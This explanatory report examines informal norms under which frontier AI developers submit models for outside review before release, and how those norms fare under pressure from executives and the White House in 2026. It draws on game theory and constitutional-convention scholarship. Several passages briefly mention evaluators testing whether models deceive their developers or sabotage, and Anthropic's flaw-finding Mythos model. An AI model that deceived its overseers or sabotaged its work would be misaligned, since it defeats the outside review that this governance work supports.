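# Informal outside-approval norms for releasing frontier AI systems, and how they fare under executive pressure

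## What an outside-approval norm is and who takes part

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released a new family of models, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the US government had asked for the restriction and knew who the partners were. A day earlier, Gold had reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the government had no working framework for such reviews and that AI companies were unsure which agency was in charge. No law required OpenAI to agree to the request, but it did, while stating that it did not want the process to become "the long-term default". Why would a company let an outsider restrict a release when no court would enforce the restriction, and would it continue to do so if its own leaders or a president wanted something else?

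An *outside-approval norm* is a shared expectation, not enforceable in court, that a developer will consult a party outside the company before a high-risk release. Developers and governments have come to expect this for very capable AI models, though in most places no statute makes the outside party's consent a condition of release. The term "approval" is used loosely, since the outside party often only tests the model and the company decides whether to release it.

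### Frontier models and the stages of release

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use at the time. The definition follows the wording of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where 16 AI firms signed voluntary safety commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. Because the standard changes as new models come into use, nobody can draw up a lasting list of the models that need a review. In June 2026 officials compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed Washington. Gold's source told her that OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos.

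US officials also use a narrower category, the *covered frontier model*, for models subject to the voluntary review in President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of cyber capability. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might therefore fall outside the order and still be a frontier model in the ordinary sense.

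Companies release models in stages. During *internal use*, only the company's staff and software agents work with the model. A *limited preview* opens it to a few chosen customers, and *general availability* opens it to the public. GPT-5.6 went first to selected organisations through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex, while ordinary ChatGPT users had to wait.

An outside review done only before general availability does not cover a model's earlier use inside the company. Inc. Russia, citing the news site Axios, reported in November 2026 that the strongest models at OpenAI and Anthropic were running only inside the companies. Anthropic commented that keeping a model from the public does not make it safe. In June, the commentator Andrew Curran, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, had pointed out that limits on release do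 not slow training, so the gap between what the public has and what the companies have would widen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants companies to assess risks before internal use too, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

### Access, advice and veto

Outsiders differ widely in how much power they have over a release. *Access* lets an outsider test the model, *advice* lets it also recommend changes or a delay, and a *veto* lets it stop the release by refusing approval. What must happen after an outsider objects shows which role it has.

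The US Commerce Department gained access in spring 2026, when it announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported these agreements alongside a debate inside the administration, in which some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives an example of advice, in which METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR could dispute the company's reasoning but could not hold a model back.

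The clearest informal veto concerned Anthropic's model Mythos. Anthropic had given a few organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing and wanted to add more, but dropped the plan when the White House refused, according to *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* by the blogger thezvi. He doubted that the White House had any legal standing to refuse, but thought it would have been unwise for Anthropic to test this.

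A party can hold one of these roles without holding the others. A president can forbid a release even if nobody in government has tested the model, and an evaluator with months of access may have no influence on the release decision. Access also varies in depth. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs detect too few of its risks, whereas deeper access, to training data or the model's inner workings, raises security concerns for the developer.

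An outside party's role can also change within days. OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before the launch, which amounts to giving it access. By launch week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", which amounts to a veto over each customer. The Information obtained the memo, and Gold cited it.

### Norms, habits, contracts, promises and statutes

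A company that sends every new model to the same testers may only have a habit. The habit becomes a norm once other people count on the consultation and would object if it stopped. Outsiders can't tell which it is until the company skips a review, and if nobody complains then, it was probably only a habit.

A *contract* gives its parties a remedy in court. An evaluator and a developer can sign one about fees, confidentiality or access, but a member of the public who relied on the review could not ordinarily sue under it. Not every signed agreement requires a developer to submit models. The Commerce Department's testing unit works through agreements that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as voluntary.

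A company that makes a *published promise* commits itself publicly, though sometimes to very little. The signatories at Seoul agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could keep its word by explaining that they do not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose safety framework provides that it "may engage" outside parties "where appropriate". The developer could not break this promise whether it consulted outsiders or not. Such a promise can still help a norm develop if governments, customers or rivals come to expect outside consultation and ask questions when it doesn't happen.

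A *statute* is a law, and the state can penalise anyone who breaches it. Several American states now have statutes on frontier AI. According to Tam's November 2026 summary, *United States*, they require such things as published safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, yearly independent audits. Checking a company's compliance once a year is different from deciding whether to consent to a launch. Some bills in Congress come closer to requiring outside consent. One of them, the American AI Security Act, would generally make deployment depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If Congress passed it, a legal duty would replace the norm for the models it covered.

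An informal rule can be written down and still be unenforceable. The President signed and published the June order, for example, but it expressly creates no licensing requirement and no enforceable right. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order voluntary in form and then listed what it sets up, including classified benchmarks and a review window before release. Another law firm, Taft, advised developers in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part "may become an industry norm". An order without penalties can create such a norm by giving everyone the same idea of what a responsible company does.

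The people concerned can check whether a norm is being followed only if they can read what it requires. The government finished the detailed framework under the order in August 2026 but did not make it public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Companies inside the arrangement may know what officials expect of them, but customers, journalists and smaller developers cannot tell whether anyone is meeting those expectations.

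### The parties

The *developers* at the American frontier are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, as builders of frontier models. A developer's senior managers normally decide when to release a model. The *board* oversees them and can insist on an outside review or let them do without one, but its own approval is internal and does not satisfy the norm. *Partners* are the firms that host a model, invest in the developer or get early access. GPT-5.6 had 20 partners at first, and Amazon's Bedrock platform offered access to the model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. Firms on the partner list benefit from it, so they have little reason to complain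 about how officials drew it up.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a small unit in the US Commerce Department do much of the official testing. Neither can forbid a release on its own authority. The American unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although some pages on its site still use CAISI. It runs unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Its distance from the White House is disputed. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the unit had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

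*Private evaluators* work alongside them. METR appears most often in accounts of frontier testing, and Apollo Research, based in London, is known for testing whether models deceive their developers. These groups depend on the companies they examine. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model uninvited risk losing access or facing legal threats. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman behind the American AI Security Act, says outside testing organisations also lack the capacity and security clearances to take the government's place. He is arguing for his own bill, but his point about clearances is hard to dispute where the tests are classified.

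The last party is *heads of government* and the officials who act for them. Different parts of the government usually make different demands. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, made the request about GPT-5.6, according to Raj (2026), *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*, which relays Axios. Meanwhile, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was pressing Altman to get other agencies to sign off even on the limited version, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, which relays The Guardian.

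### Two senses of executive pressure

*Executive pressure* is pressure on the norm from a company's top managers, or from a president or prime minister and the officials who act for them.

Managers mostly have reason to push for release. Inc. Russia's account of the Axios reporting describes researchers who feared that commercial interests and competition would affect decisions about new products, since a company that delays can lose customers and its technical lead. Competition becomes executive pressure only when a chief executive shortens a test or overrides a reviewer because of it.

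Political leaders can weaken or strengthen the expectation of outside review. Trump weakened it on his first day back in office, when he rescinded an order by President Biden that had asked developers for safety evaluations. Some fifteen months later, according to Axios, his White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for new models, which strengthened the expectation but began to replace independent opinion with the president's own permission. A norm can be lost either way, so asking whether political pressure led to more or less review is not enough.

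### Four outcomes

When a developer approaches a high-risk release, the norm can fare in four ways.

The norm is *honoured* when the outsider sees the model in time and the developer deals with what the outsider finds. The best sign of this is a dated record in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, of who examined the model, what they reported and what changed. Changes that required the developer to give something up are the strongest evidence. A review that found nothing wrong is weak evidence of the norm's strength, because the developer gave up nothing by listening.

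The norm is *bypassed* when the developer releases without the expected consultation, or consults too late or too narrowly for it to matter. Signs of a bypass are a launch with no prior outside review, or a review that began after the launch date was fixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies frequently update systems without giving third parties access for a new assessment. Some of those updates are surely too small for anyone to expect a review, so the number of bypasses depends heavily on how large an update must be before a review is expected.

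Companies may also *keep the norm in form but not in effect*. They continue to name outside testers with each release, but nothing the testers could find would change a decision. The signs are that testers don't get access to the systems in question and that their reports lead to no visible response. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most third-party evaluations have given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems, even as more developers mention such evaluations in their safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that system cards often omit the methods. Missing detail is weaker evidence than missing access, because evaluators sign confidentiality terms and a serious review may therefore appear only briefly in a system card.

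Finally, the norm can turn into *de facto licensing*, in which companies need official permission in practice although no law requires it. One sign of this is that a company is ready to launch but publicly waits for officials to say yes. Critics of the Trump administration say this happened in 2026. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites Altman's public statement that OpenAI had planned an open launch, and an Axios report of July 8 that the administration had given GPT-5.6 "the green light". It also argues that the export controls the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models, two weeks before OpenAI's preview, served as a threat to everyone else. The White House rejects the description. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that an official told CNBC the White House gives no approvals. According to reporter.gr's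 *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the White House also said that cooperation is voluntary and that companies decide the timing and extent of their releases themselves.

That denial fits the text of the June order better than it fits OpenAI's own account of its launch. Adam Conner wrote both the think tank's analysis and the Lawfare article that uses the same term, so there are fewer separate critics than there appear to be. A case where a company refused a request and launched without suffering for it would settle the matter. OpenAI agreed to the request it received and Anthropic gave way over Glasswing, so neither episode shows what happens to a company that refuses.

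*Erosion* is a lasting decline in how much the parties follow the norm or expect others to follow it, so no single instance of these outcomes amounts to erosion. If a bypass provokes protest and the company does not repeat it, the expectation may even end up stronger.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on when such norms hold. Theory can explain why a self-interested company might follow a rule that no one can enforce, but a model that fits the facts does not prove that anyone reasoned that way. Written commitments record what people promised, which may differ greatly from what they did. Case reports come closest to the actual decisions, but many rely on unnamed sources, and reporters are more likely to hear about disputes than about quiet compliance. Counts across many releases correct for that bias, though they depend on what companies choose to publish. The histories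 of nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and vaccines have known outcomes, but they are few, and those industries were built quite differently. Experiments can isolate a single cause, but their volunteers usually have little at stake. Survey respondents say what they expect they would do, but few have had to decide on a release.

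## Why an unenforceable rule can bind: the theory

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 although no court could have made it do so. It may have feared retaliation, felt an obligation, or expected its rivals to accept the same limits. Philosophers, political scientists and constitutional lawyers have long studied rules that people keep without legal compulsion, though mostly in families, parliaments and presidencies. They have not agreed on a single theory. According to *A Theory of Constitutional Norms*, scholars have many definitions of constitutional norms but no general account of them. Several partial accounts apply to a release norm, and they give different reasons why it might hold or fail.

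### Expectations about other people

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a *normative expectation*). Some people also need to believe that those who expect them to follow the rule may punish or reward them.

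A social norm differs from a moral conviction because people's preference for following it depends on whether others do. A chief executive who would stop submitting models for review when rivals stopped is following a norm, while one who would continue regardless is acting on principle. A norm can also exist while nobody follows it, if enough people would follow it when they expected others to do the same. A year of skipped reviews would therefore not prove that the norm had gone.

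Bicchieri applies the definition to *mixed-motive games*, in which people's interests conflict but all of them could gain by cooperating. A purely selfish player takes advantage of the others. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, so players who follow the norm only have to coordinate. A player who stops expecting the others to cooperate is again tempted to take advantage of them.

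A leading developer therefore damages a release norm more by skipping outside approval openly than by hiding it, because an open breach changes what the other developers believe. Hidden breaches could go on for a long time. Bicchieri hypothesizes that norms about private behaviour last longer because nobody observes compliance directly, but may decay very quickly once people learn how common breaches are. Reviews of models that a company uses only internally are private in this way.

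Developers may also avoid the norm without breaking it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. They accepted that favours had to be repaid, so they avoided owing any. Similarly, a developer can describe a powerful new model as a minor update so that the norm of seeking outside approval doesn't seem to apply.

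Sceptics doubt that norms explain anything, since people often ignore the ones they profess. They see no reason to credit a norm with people's compliance if the same norm is present when people don't comply. Bicchieri replies that conditional preferences should produce uneven compliance, because people's expectations differ between situations. Her reply works only if researchers measure expectations separately from behaviour. Otherwise they could explain any breach afterwards by saying that expectations must have changed. Experimenters can ask volunteers what they expect before they act, but it is much harder to find out what a handful of chief executives believed before a launch.

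### From a practice to an obligation

Constitutional lawyers face a similar problem when they ask whether officials are following a rule or merely a habit. They call a non-legal rule of the constitution a *convention*. One example is the rule that the British monarch acts on ministers' advice. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings proposed a test for conventions, which Perry and Tucker quote and examine in *Top-Down Constitutional Conventions*. He asked what the precedents were, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there was a reason for the rule. One precedent might be enough if there was a good reason for the rule, but without a reason even a long string of precedents would not be, unless those involved clearly regarded themselves as bound. Courts in Canada, India and the United Kingdom have endorsed the test.

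By this test, a release norm could form quickly. The GPT-5.6 launch is a precedent, and the danger of a model that finds software flaws is at least an arguable reason. OpenAI's beliefs are the difficulty, since its public reservations suggest it wanted to avoid setting a precedent. A company's statements when it complies are therefore evidence of whether a norm has formed, along with the compliance itself.

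The test requires people to believe that the rule already binds them. Perry and Tucker object that the first people to believe this must have been wrong, since the rule did not exist yet, and that it would be strange if every convention began with a mistake. They repair the test by replacing belief with *acceptance*, an idea from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. People accept a rule when they act as if everyone concerned ought to follow it, for example by criticising those who break it and treating such criticism from others as legitimate. People can choose to accept a rule for practical reasons before it is established, so nobody has to be mistaken. On this version, a developer that skips a review and offers an excuse accepts that it owed somebody a review, whereas one that asks why anyone expected a review does not.

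Perry and Tucker also argue that someone in authority can create a convention by announcing it. For example, the British prime minister can add rules to the Ministerial Code, a document on ministers' conduct, and ministers treat the new rules as binding because they already accept that they must follow the Code. Several scholars hold instead that only practice can create a convention. Even on Perry and Tucker's view, the White House could not create a release norm just by announcing one, because developers would first have to accept that its requests bind them.

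A promise binds only whoever makes it, so a chief executive who personally agrees to outside reviews has not bound a successor. Perry and Tucker argue that an institution can bind itself if there is already a practice of institutions keeping their word. A commitment is therefore more likely to outlast a company's leaders if the company adopts it as policy.

### How such norms begin

A norm's usefulness does not explain how it arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* makes this point against theorists who infer a norm's cause from its function. Helmke and Levitsky (2003), in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, likewise ask researchers to identify who created an informal rule and how. The processes they list include repeated dealings, bargaining, deliberate design by a small elite, and accidents that later events lock in.

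An alarming incident can start the process by supplying a *focal point*, a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Mythos served as one in 2026, when officials measured GPT-5.6 against it. People can agree more easily on a comparison with a known model than on an abstract threshold. But the norm may then cover only dangers that resemble the first one.

A first mover can then turn one decision into a practice. Perry and Tucker describe how two British peers, Lord Salisbury and Lord Addison, agreed that the House of Lords would give a second reading to bills that came from the Commons and carried out the government's manifesto. They kept to the agreement and encouraged others to do so, and over time it became a convention. A developer that submits to review before its rivals do may gain a reputation for care, which helps it with customers and officials, but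 it gains little if a careless rival can easily stage a similar review.

The practice then spreads by imitation. When most leading developers name an outside tester, a developer without one stands out, and lawyers begin to advise their clients to take part. Copying explains why people come to expect a review, but not why they come to think that a developer owes one. Bicchieri (2010) addresses this problem in *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior* by asking what models of how norms emerge should tell us about normative expectations.

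Companies may also adopt a norm to forestall a law. *How Constitutional Norms Break Down* (Chafetz and Pozen, 2018) describes how the Justice Department issued guidelines limiting its subpoenas of journalists in the early 1970s, during President Nixon's conflicts with the press. The executive may have bound itself to avoid stricter limits from Congress or the courts. AI developers have a similar motive while bills on mandatory review are before Congress. But if Congress holds back, every developer benefits, including any that skipped its reviews, so each has some reason to leave the effort to the others. The motive also disappears once a bill is clearly dead. If this motive matters much, we would expect developers to consult more readily when a law looks likely.

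### A repeated game between two developers

A simple game shows how much a selfish company must value future earnings before it will consult an outsider. Suppose that two developers each release one model per round, with the following hypothetical earnings. If both consult an outsider before release, each earns 10. If only one skips the consultation, it gets to market sooner and earns 14, while the other earns 6. If both skip it, customers trust neither and each earns 7.

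In a single round, each developer earns more by skipping, whether the other complies (14 instead of 10) or skips (7 instead of 6). Both therefore skip and earn 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, one of the mixed-motive games that Bicchieri discusses.

Now suppose the rounds continue without a fixed end. The *discount factor* d, a number between 0 and 1, is what a unit of earnings in the next round is worth today. It is low when managers are impatient or doubt that the company will survive. Both developers follow a plan called a *grim trigger*, in which they consult until somebody detects a skip and then both skip in every later round. Let q be the probability that a skip is detected, and assume that the other developer cannot infer a skip from its own earnings, which vary for many reasons.

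A developer that always consults earns 10 + 10d + 10d² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1-d). A developer that skips once earns 14 now. With probability q its rival finds out, and each later round brings 7. With probability 1-q nobody notices, and each later round brings 10. Consulting is at least as good as skipping if

10/(1-d) ≥ 14 + d × [7q + 10(1-q)]/(1-d).

Multiplying both sides by 1-d and collecting terms gives

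4(1-d) ≤ 3qd.

The 4 is the immediate gain from skipping alone (14 instead of 10), and the 3 is the loss in each later round if the skip is discovered (7 instead of 10). Solving for d gives d ≥ 4/(4+3q).

When every skip comes to light, q is 1 and d must be at least 0.571. At d = 0.5, consulting forever is worth 20 and skipping is worth 14 + 7 = 21, so the developer skips. At d = 0.8, consulting is worth 50 and skipping 42, so the developer consults. If only half of all skips come to light, d must be at least 0.727. The minimum d also rises with the gain from skipping. If a lone skip yields 20 instead of 14, d must be at least 0.769 even when every skip comes to light, so a norm that holds for routine releases may fail when a company thinks that one launch could decide the market.

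A high enough d makes lasting consultation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to skip in every round, neither gains by consulting alone, whatever the value of d. Which pattern they settle into depends on what they expect of each other, as in Bicchieri's account. The players here, however, care only about money and what the rival will do. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game-theoretic accounts of norms*, describe preferences that also depend on beliefs about how people ought to behave. A manager with such a preference might consult at a lower d than the formula requires.

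### Pressure on the players

Executive pressure changes the payoffs. Suppose an official, or the company's own chief executive, offers a reward of 2 for skipping consultation. If the reward comes only once, the gain from a first skip rises from 4 to 6, and the minimum d needed to sustain consultation under perfect detection rises from 0.571 to 0.667. A standing reward of 2 for every skip does more harm. The company then earns 9 instead of 7 after consultation has broken down, so it loses less from the breakdown and d must reach 0.857. With a standing reward of 3, it loses nothing from the breakdown, and no level of patience below d = 1 will keep it consulting.

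| Situation | Lowest d at which consulting can last |
|---|---|
| Every skip comes to light | 0.571 |
| Half of all skips come to light | 0.727 |
| Every skip comes to light, and a lone skip pays 20 | 0.769 |
| Every skip comes to light, with a single reward of 2 | 0.667 |
| Every skip comes to light, with a reward of 2 for each skip | 0.857 |
| A certain penalty of 4 for each skip | any d |

An official can also support the norm by penalizing companies that skip review. If the penalty is guaranteed and is at least 4, a company that skips alone earns no more than 10, so even one that cares nothing for the future has no reason to skip. If the official catches only half of the skips, the penalty must be at least 8. Compliance may then look perfect, but the company is obeying the official rather than the norm, and it will also skip when the official tells it to. If the official loses interest,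 the earlier condition on d applies again, and it may be harder to meet if rivals and journalists have stopped watching for skipped reviews.

Full compliance under a powerful official therefore cannot show whether a norm exists. The evidence has to come from a time when the official was indifferent to the review or wanted it skipped.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, a developer either consults or skips, and the other side either finds out or doesn't. In practice, the developer and the reviewer may be the only ones who know how deep a test went, and a shallow review can look like a serious one from outside. Somebody may also mistake a proper review for a skip. If the chance of that is 5 percent in each round, a grim trigger will end consultation after 20 rounds on average. Consultation would survive such mistakes under a milder punishment, but the milder punishment would deter less.

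Punishment is harder to organise when there are more than two developers. If one developer skips a review and another retaliates by skipping its own reviews, the retaliation also hurts rivals that followed the norm. Each developer would rather someone else complained. New developers may never have accepted the norm.

Governments change as well, and a new one may reward what the last one penalised. A developer that foresees this will put less weight on future goodwill. In the game, the reviewer also has nothing to gain or lose. Real reviewers want access, funding and influence, and one that fears losing access may report less than it finds.

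Finally, the payoffs count only the developers' earnings and leave out harm to the public. If a developer earns 20 by skipping consultation while the other consults, the two together earn 26 in that round, compared with 20 when both consult. They would therefore earn more by taking turns to skip. Companies might sustain an arrangement for a long time that protects only themselves.

### Who restrains the official

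In the game, the official's wishes are fixed, but other parties may be able to restrain an official who wants a review skipped. The political scientist Barry Weingast studied the general problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). He treats respect for citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens, who have to police the officials. Citizens' unequal positions make the problem hard to solve when each group acts separately. Limits on officials last only if respecting them is in the officials' own interest.

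Developers, their customers, investors and legislators would have to act together to defend a release norm. A president who overrides a tester to favour one developer can expect that developer's support, and the others may stay quiet because they hope for favours later. Weingast's account suggests that the norm will hold against a president only if developers also object when a rival is harmed. To do that, they need to know what counts as an abuse, which is difficult because the government's testing framework is unpublished.

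The same rule also has different effects depending on whether a ruler can easily revise it. Weingast and the economist Douglass North made this argument about seventeenth-century England, and PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarises it. A president can revise or rescind an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's. Developers therefore have less reason to rely on the June order than on a statute with the same wording.

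Helmke and Levitsky argue that because power and resources are usually unequal, informal rules are more likely to arise through conflict and coercion than through pure coordination. This is grounds for objecting to Weingast's account, but he can answer that his model includes inequality and treats it as the reason citizens fail to act together. That answer is less persuasive where a government can punish its critics one at a time. If export controls hit the first developer that objects, the others may never get the chance to join it.

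In *Presidential Norms and Article II* (2018), the law professor Daphna Renan argues that the unwritten norms of the presidency both add to a president's power and constrain it. An expectation of review before release commits the government to consult its testers before it reacts to a model, but it also gives the White House influence over companies that it does not have by statute. Renan also holds that courts can do little to protect presidential norms, because a breach often gives nobody a legal claim. A developer harmed by an arbitrary refusal might have no such claim. Renan (2020) repeats the earlier article's description of these norms as "inherently provisional". They settle officials' obligations for a time and shape the argument about what those obligations should be next. On this view, a release norm is likely to shift from one president to the next even if nobody openly abandons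 it.

*Constitutional Norms* argues that democracies depend on norms to work properly, so damage to those norms is also damage to democratic principles. It is responding to the view, held by some critics, that discussing norms is a distraction. It quotes one commentator who wrote "Let us hear no more of norms" because he thought President Trump was attacking deep principles and not mere norms. Consulting outsiders before releasing a model matters for a similar reason, since people outside the company have few other ways of learning whether the model is safe. That is a reply to anyone who might object that only the model's safety matters, and not whether the company consulted someone.

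In *The Law Presidents Make* (2017), Renan discusses the lawyers who review the legality of what the executive branch does. Other scholars had mourned the loss of this review as an external check on the president. Renan answers that it was never external, because it is a tool of presidential administration. The same reasoning applies to a testing unit in the Commerce Department, which can be independent of OpenAI without being independent of the president. Such a unit is therefore poorly placed to resist pressure from the White House.

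Even so, presidents sometimes leave their subordinates alone. Adrian Vermeule's *The Third Bound* (2016) describes a convention that keeps presidents from directing the cases that agencies decide on a formal record. A department head may have legal authority to intervene in these cases, and the president directs department heads, but Elena Kagan observed that President Clinton never publicly tried to direct such a case. A rule of restraint can therefore protect a reviewer from its own superior. However, agency cases leave a record and have parties who will complain about interference, while a confidential model test may have neither.

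### Informal rules beside the law

A release norm also has to operate alongside existing law. Helmke and Levitsky define formal institutions as rules that people establish openly, through channels others accept as official. They define informal institutions as shared rules, usually unwritten, that people create and enforce outside those channels. By these definitions, the June order is formal even though it is voluntary, while the customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6 was informal.

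Helmke and Levitsky sort informal institutions into four types according to whether the formal rules work in practice and whether the people who use the informal rule want the outcome the formal rules are meant to produce.

| Type | Do the formal rules work? | Do the goals match? | Example from Helmke and Levitsky | A release norm of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | Yes | Yes | Customs of courtesy and specialisation in the US Senate | Developers obey a law on safety frameworks and, by custom, also invite outside tests |
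| Accommodating | Yes | No | Informal power-sharing in Chile under a constitution from the dictatorship | A developer obeys an audit law to the letter but shows the auditor little |
| Substitutive | No | Yes | "Gentleman's agreements" over disputed elections in Mexico | Voluntary review stands in for a licensing law that does not exist or does not work |
| Competing | No | No | Ghanaian civil servants who owed jobs and favours to their kin | Officials clear models from loyal companies against their agency's own rules |

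A norm's type affects how it is likely to end. The Mexican agreements lost their appeal in the 1990s as the electoral courts became more credible. Voluntary review in the United States currently looks mostly substitutive, so an effective statute should make companies rely on it less. A complementary norm depends more on how the law is written, because a redesigned law may close the gap the norm had filled. Either change could be fast. Helmke and Levitsky point out that the centuries-old practice of foot-binding in China disappeared within a generation, although many scholars describe informal institutions as very slow to change.

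The categories overlap, which limits their use. The White House might call its part in the GPT-5.6 launch a complement to the June order, while its critics would call it a competing rule that turned a voluntary process into a licence. Helmke and Levitsky acknowledge that one institution can fit several types and that the choice may depend on the analyst. As a more objective check, they suggest comparing outcomes under the same formal rules with and without the informal one. If developers outside the arrangement delay and modify their models as often as those inside it, the norm makes no difference.

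Chafetz and Pozen distinguish three ways in which a norm can lose its force. People *destroy* it by openly defying it, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he ran for a third term. They *decompose* it by gradually reinterpreting it while claiming to comply. The law can *displace* it, as the Twenty-Second Amendment did when it turned the two-term tradition into a legal limit.

Decomposition is the hardest to notice. Chafetz and Pozen's example is the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose written opinions once settled legal questions within the executive branch. The rule "Always consult OLC!" can turn into "Consult OLC when feasible" without anyone deciding to abandon it. They argue that this quiet revision can be more worrying than open defiance. A release norm could weaken in the same way if developers go from consulting before every major release to consulting "where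 appropriate", a phrase one company's safety framework already uses.

Writing the norm into law could stop this drift, but only if the norm is precise enough. Gould (2021), in *Codifying Constitutional Norms*, argues that codification is better suited to norms that resemble rules than to those that resemble broad standards. He adds that non-binding texts or internal rules may sometimes work better than a statute that courts enforce. A requirement to let a named body test a model before general availability resembles a rule, whereas a requirement to consult suitable experts is a standard whose meaning the parties would still have to argue about.

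### Conditions that evidence can test

If these accounts are right, a release norm is more likely to hold under the following conditions.

- The trigger is clear, so that people who read the norm separately agree on which releases need a review. Companies should then find it harder to avoid a review by relabelling a model. If vague norms turn out to hold as well as precise ones, this condition is wrong.
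- Outsiders can see a breach soon after it happens. Skipped reviews should be rarer for public launches with dated test reports than for models in internal use.
- The reviewer is credible, which means competent and able to report bad news. One would expect a record of reviews that found problems and led developers to make costly changes.
- Several parties can punish a breach, such as customers, investors, legislators and rival developers. The norm should weaken when only one official's displeasure matters, even if compliance looks perfect while that official is watching.
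- Delay costs little. Skipped or shortened reviews should cluster around launches where a rival is close behind or where the company expects an unusually large prize.
- The pressure to skip does not come from the reviewer's own superior. Under the same pressure from a president, a private or foreign evaluator should be more willing to object than a unit inside that president's administration, and an evaluator inside a company should be least able to resist that company's chief executive.

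## What the written promises and orders require

Governments and developers have written documents about outside testing since 2023. Who drafted a norm, and how, partly determines how clearly it states its trigger and how easily outsiders can see a breach. Readers cannot tell from the wording what companies did, since a company may break a precise promise or submit every model for months of testing under a vague one.

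The outsider's power under each text depends on what the developer may do after an objection and what it may do if the outsider has not answered by launch day. If the developer may launch in both cases, the outsider has no veto.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to "internal and external red-teaming", in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weaknesses. This commitment covered major public releases of models more powerful than those then on the market, so it left out models that a company used only internally. A White House fact sheet described the red-teaming as testing before release. The companies could choose the outside experts and did not promise to wait for the experts' agreement before releasing a model. The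 companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on much the same issues came into force.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a group of governments and leading developers backed the British chair's statement on safety testing. It gave governments a part in testing the next generation of models before and after deployment, especially for dangers to national security. The statement set no minimum testing period and no consequence for a bad result.

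The 16 firms that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", whether by independent bodies or their home governments. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This promise to stop was stronger than any in earlier texts, but each firm set its own thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them. Outsiders had a weaker role than in 2023, because the wording on their involvement, "how, if at all", let a firm leave them out.

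### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

The agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing unit, are more specific about access. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Under each, the institute would get access to the company's "major new models" before and after public release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding.

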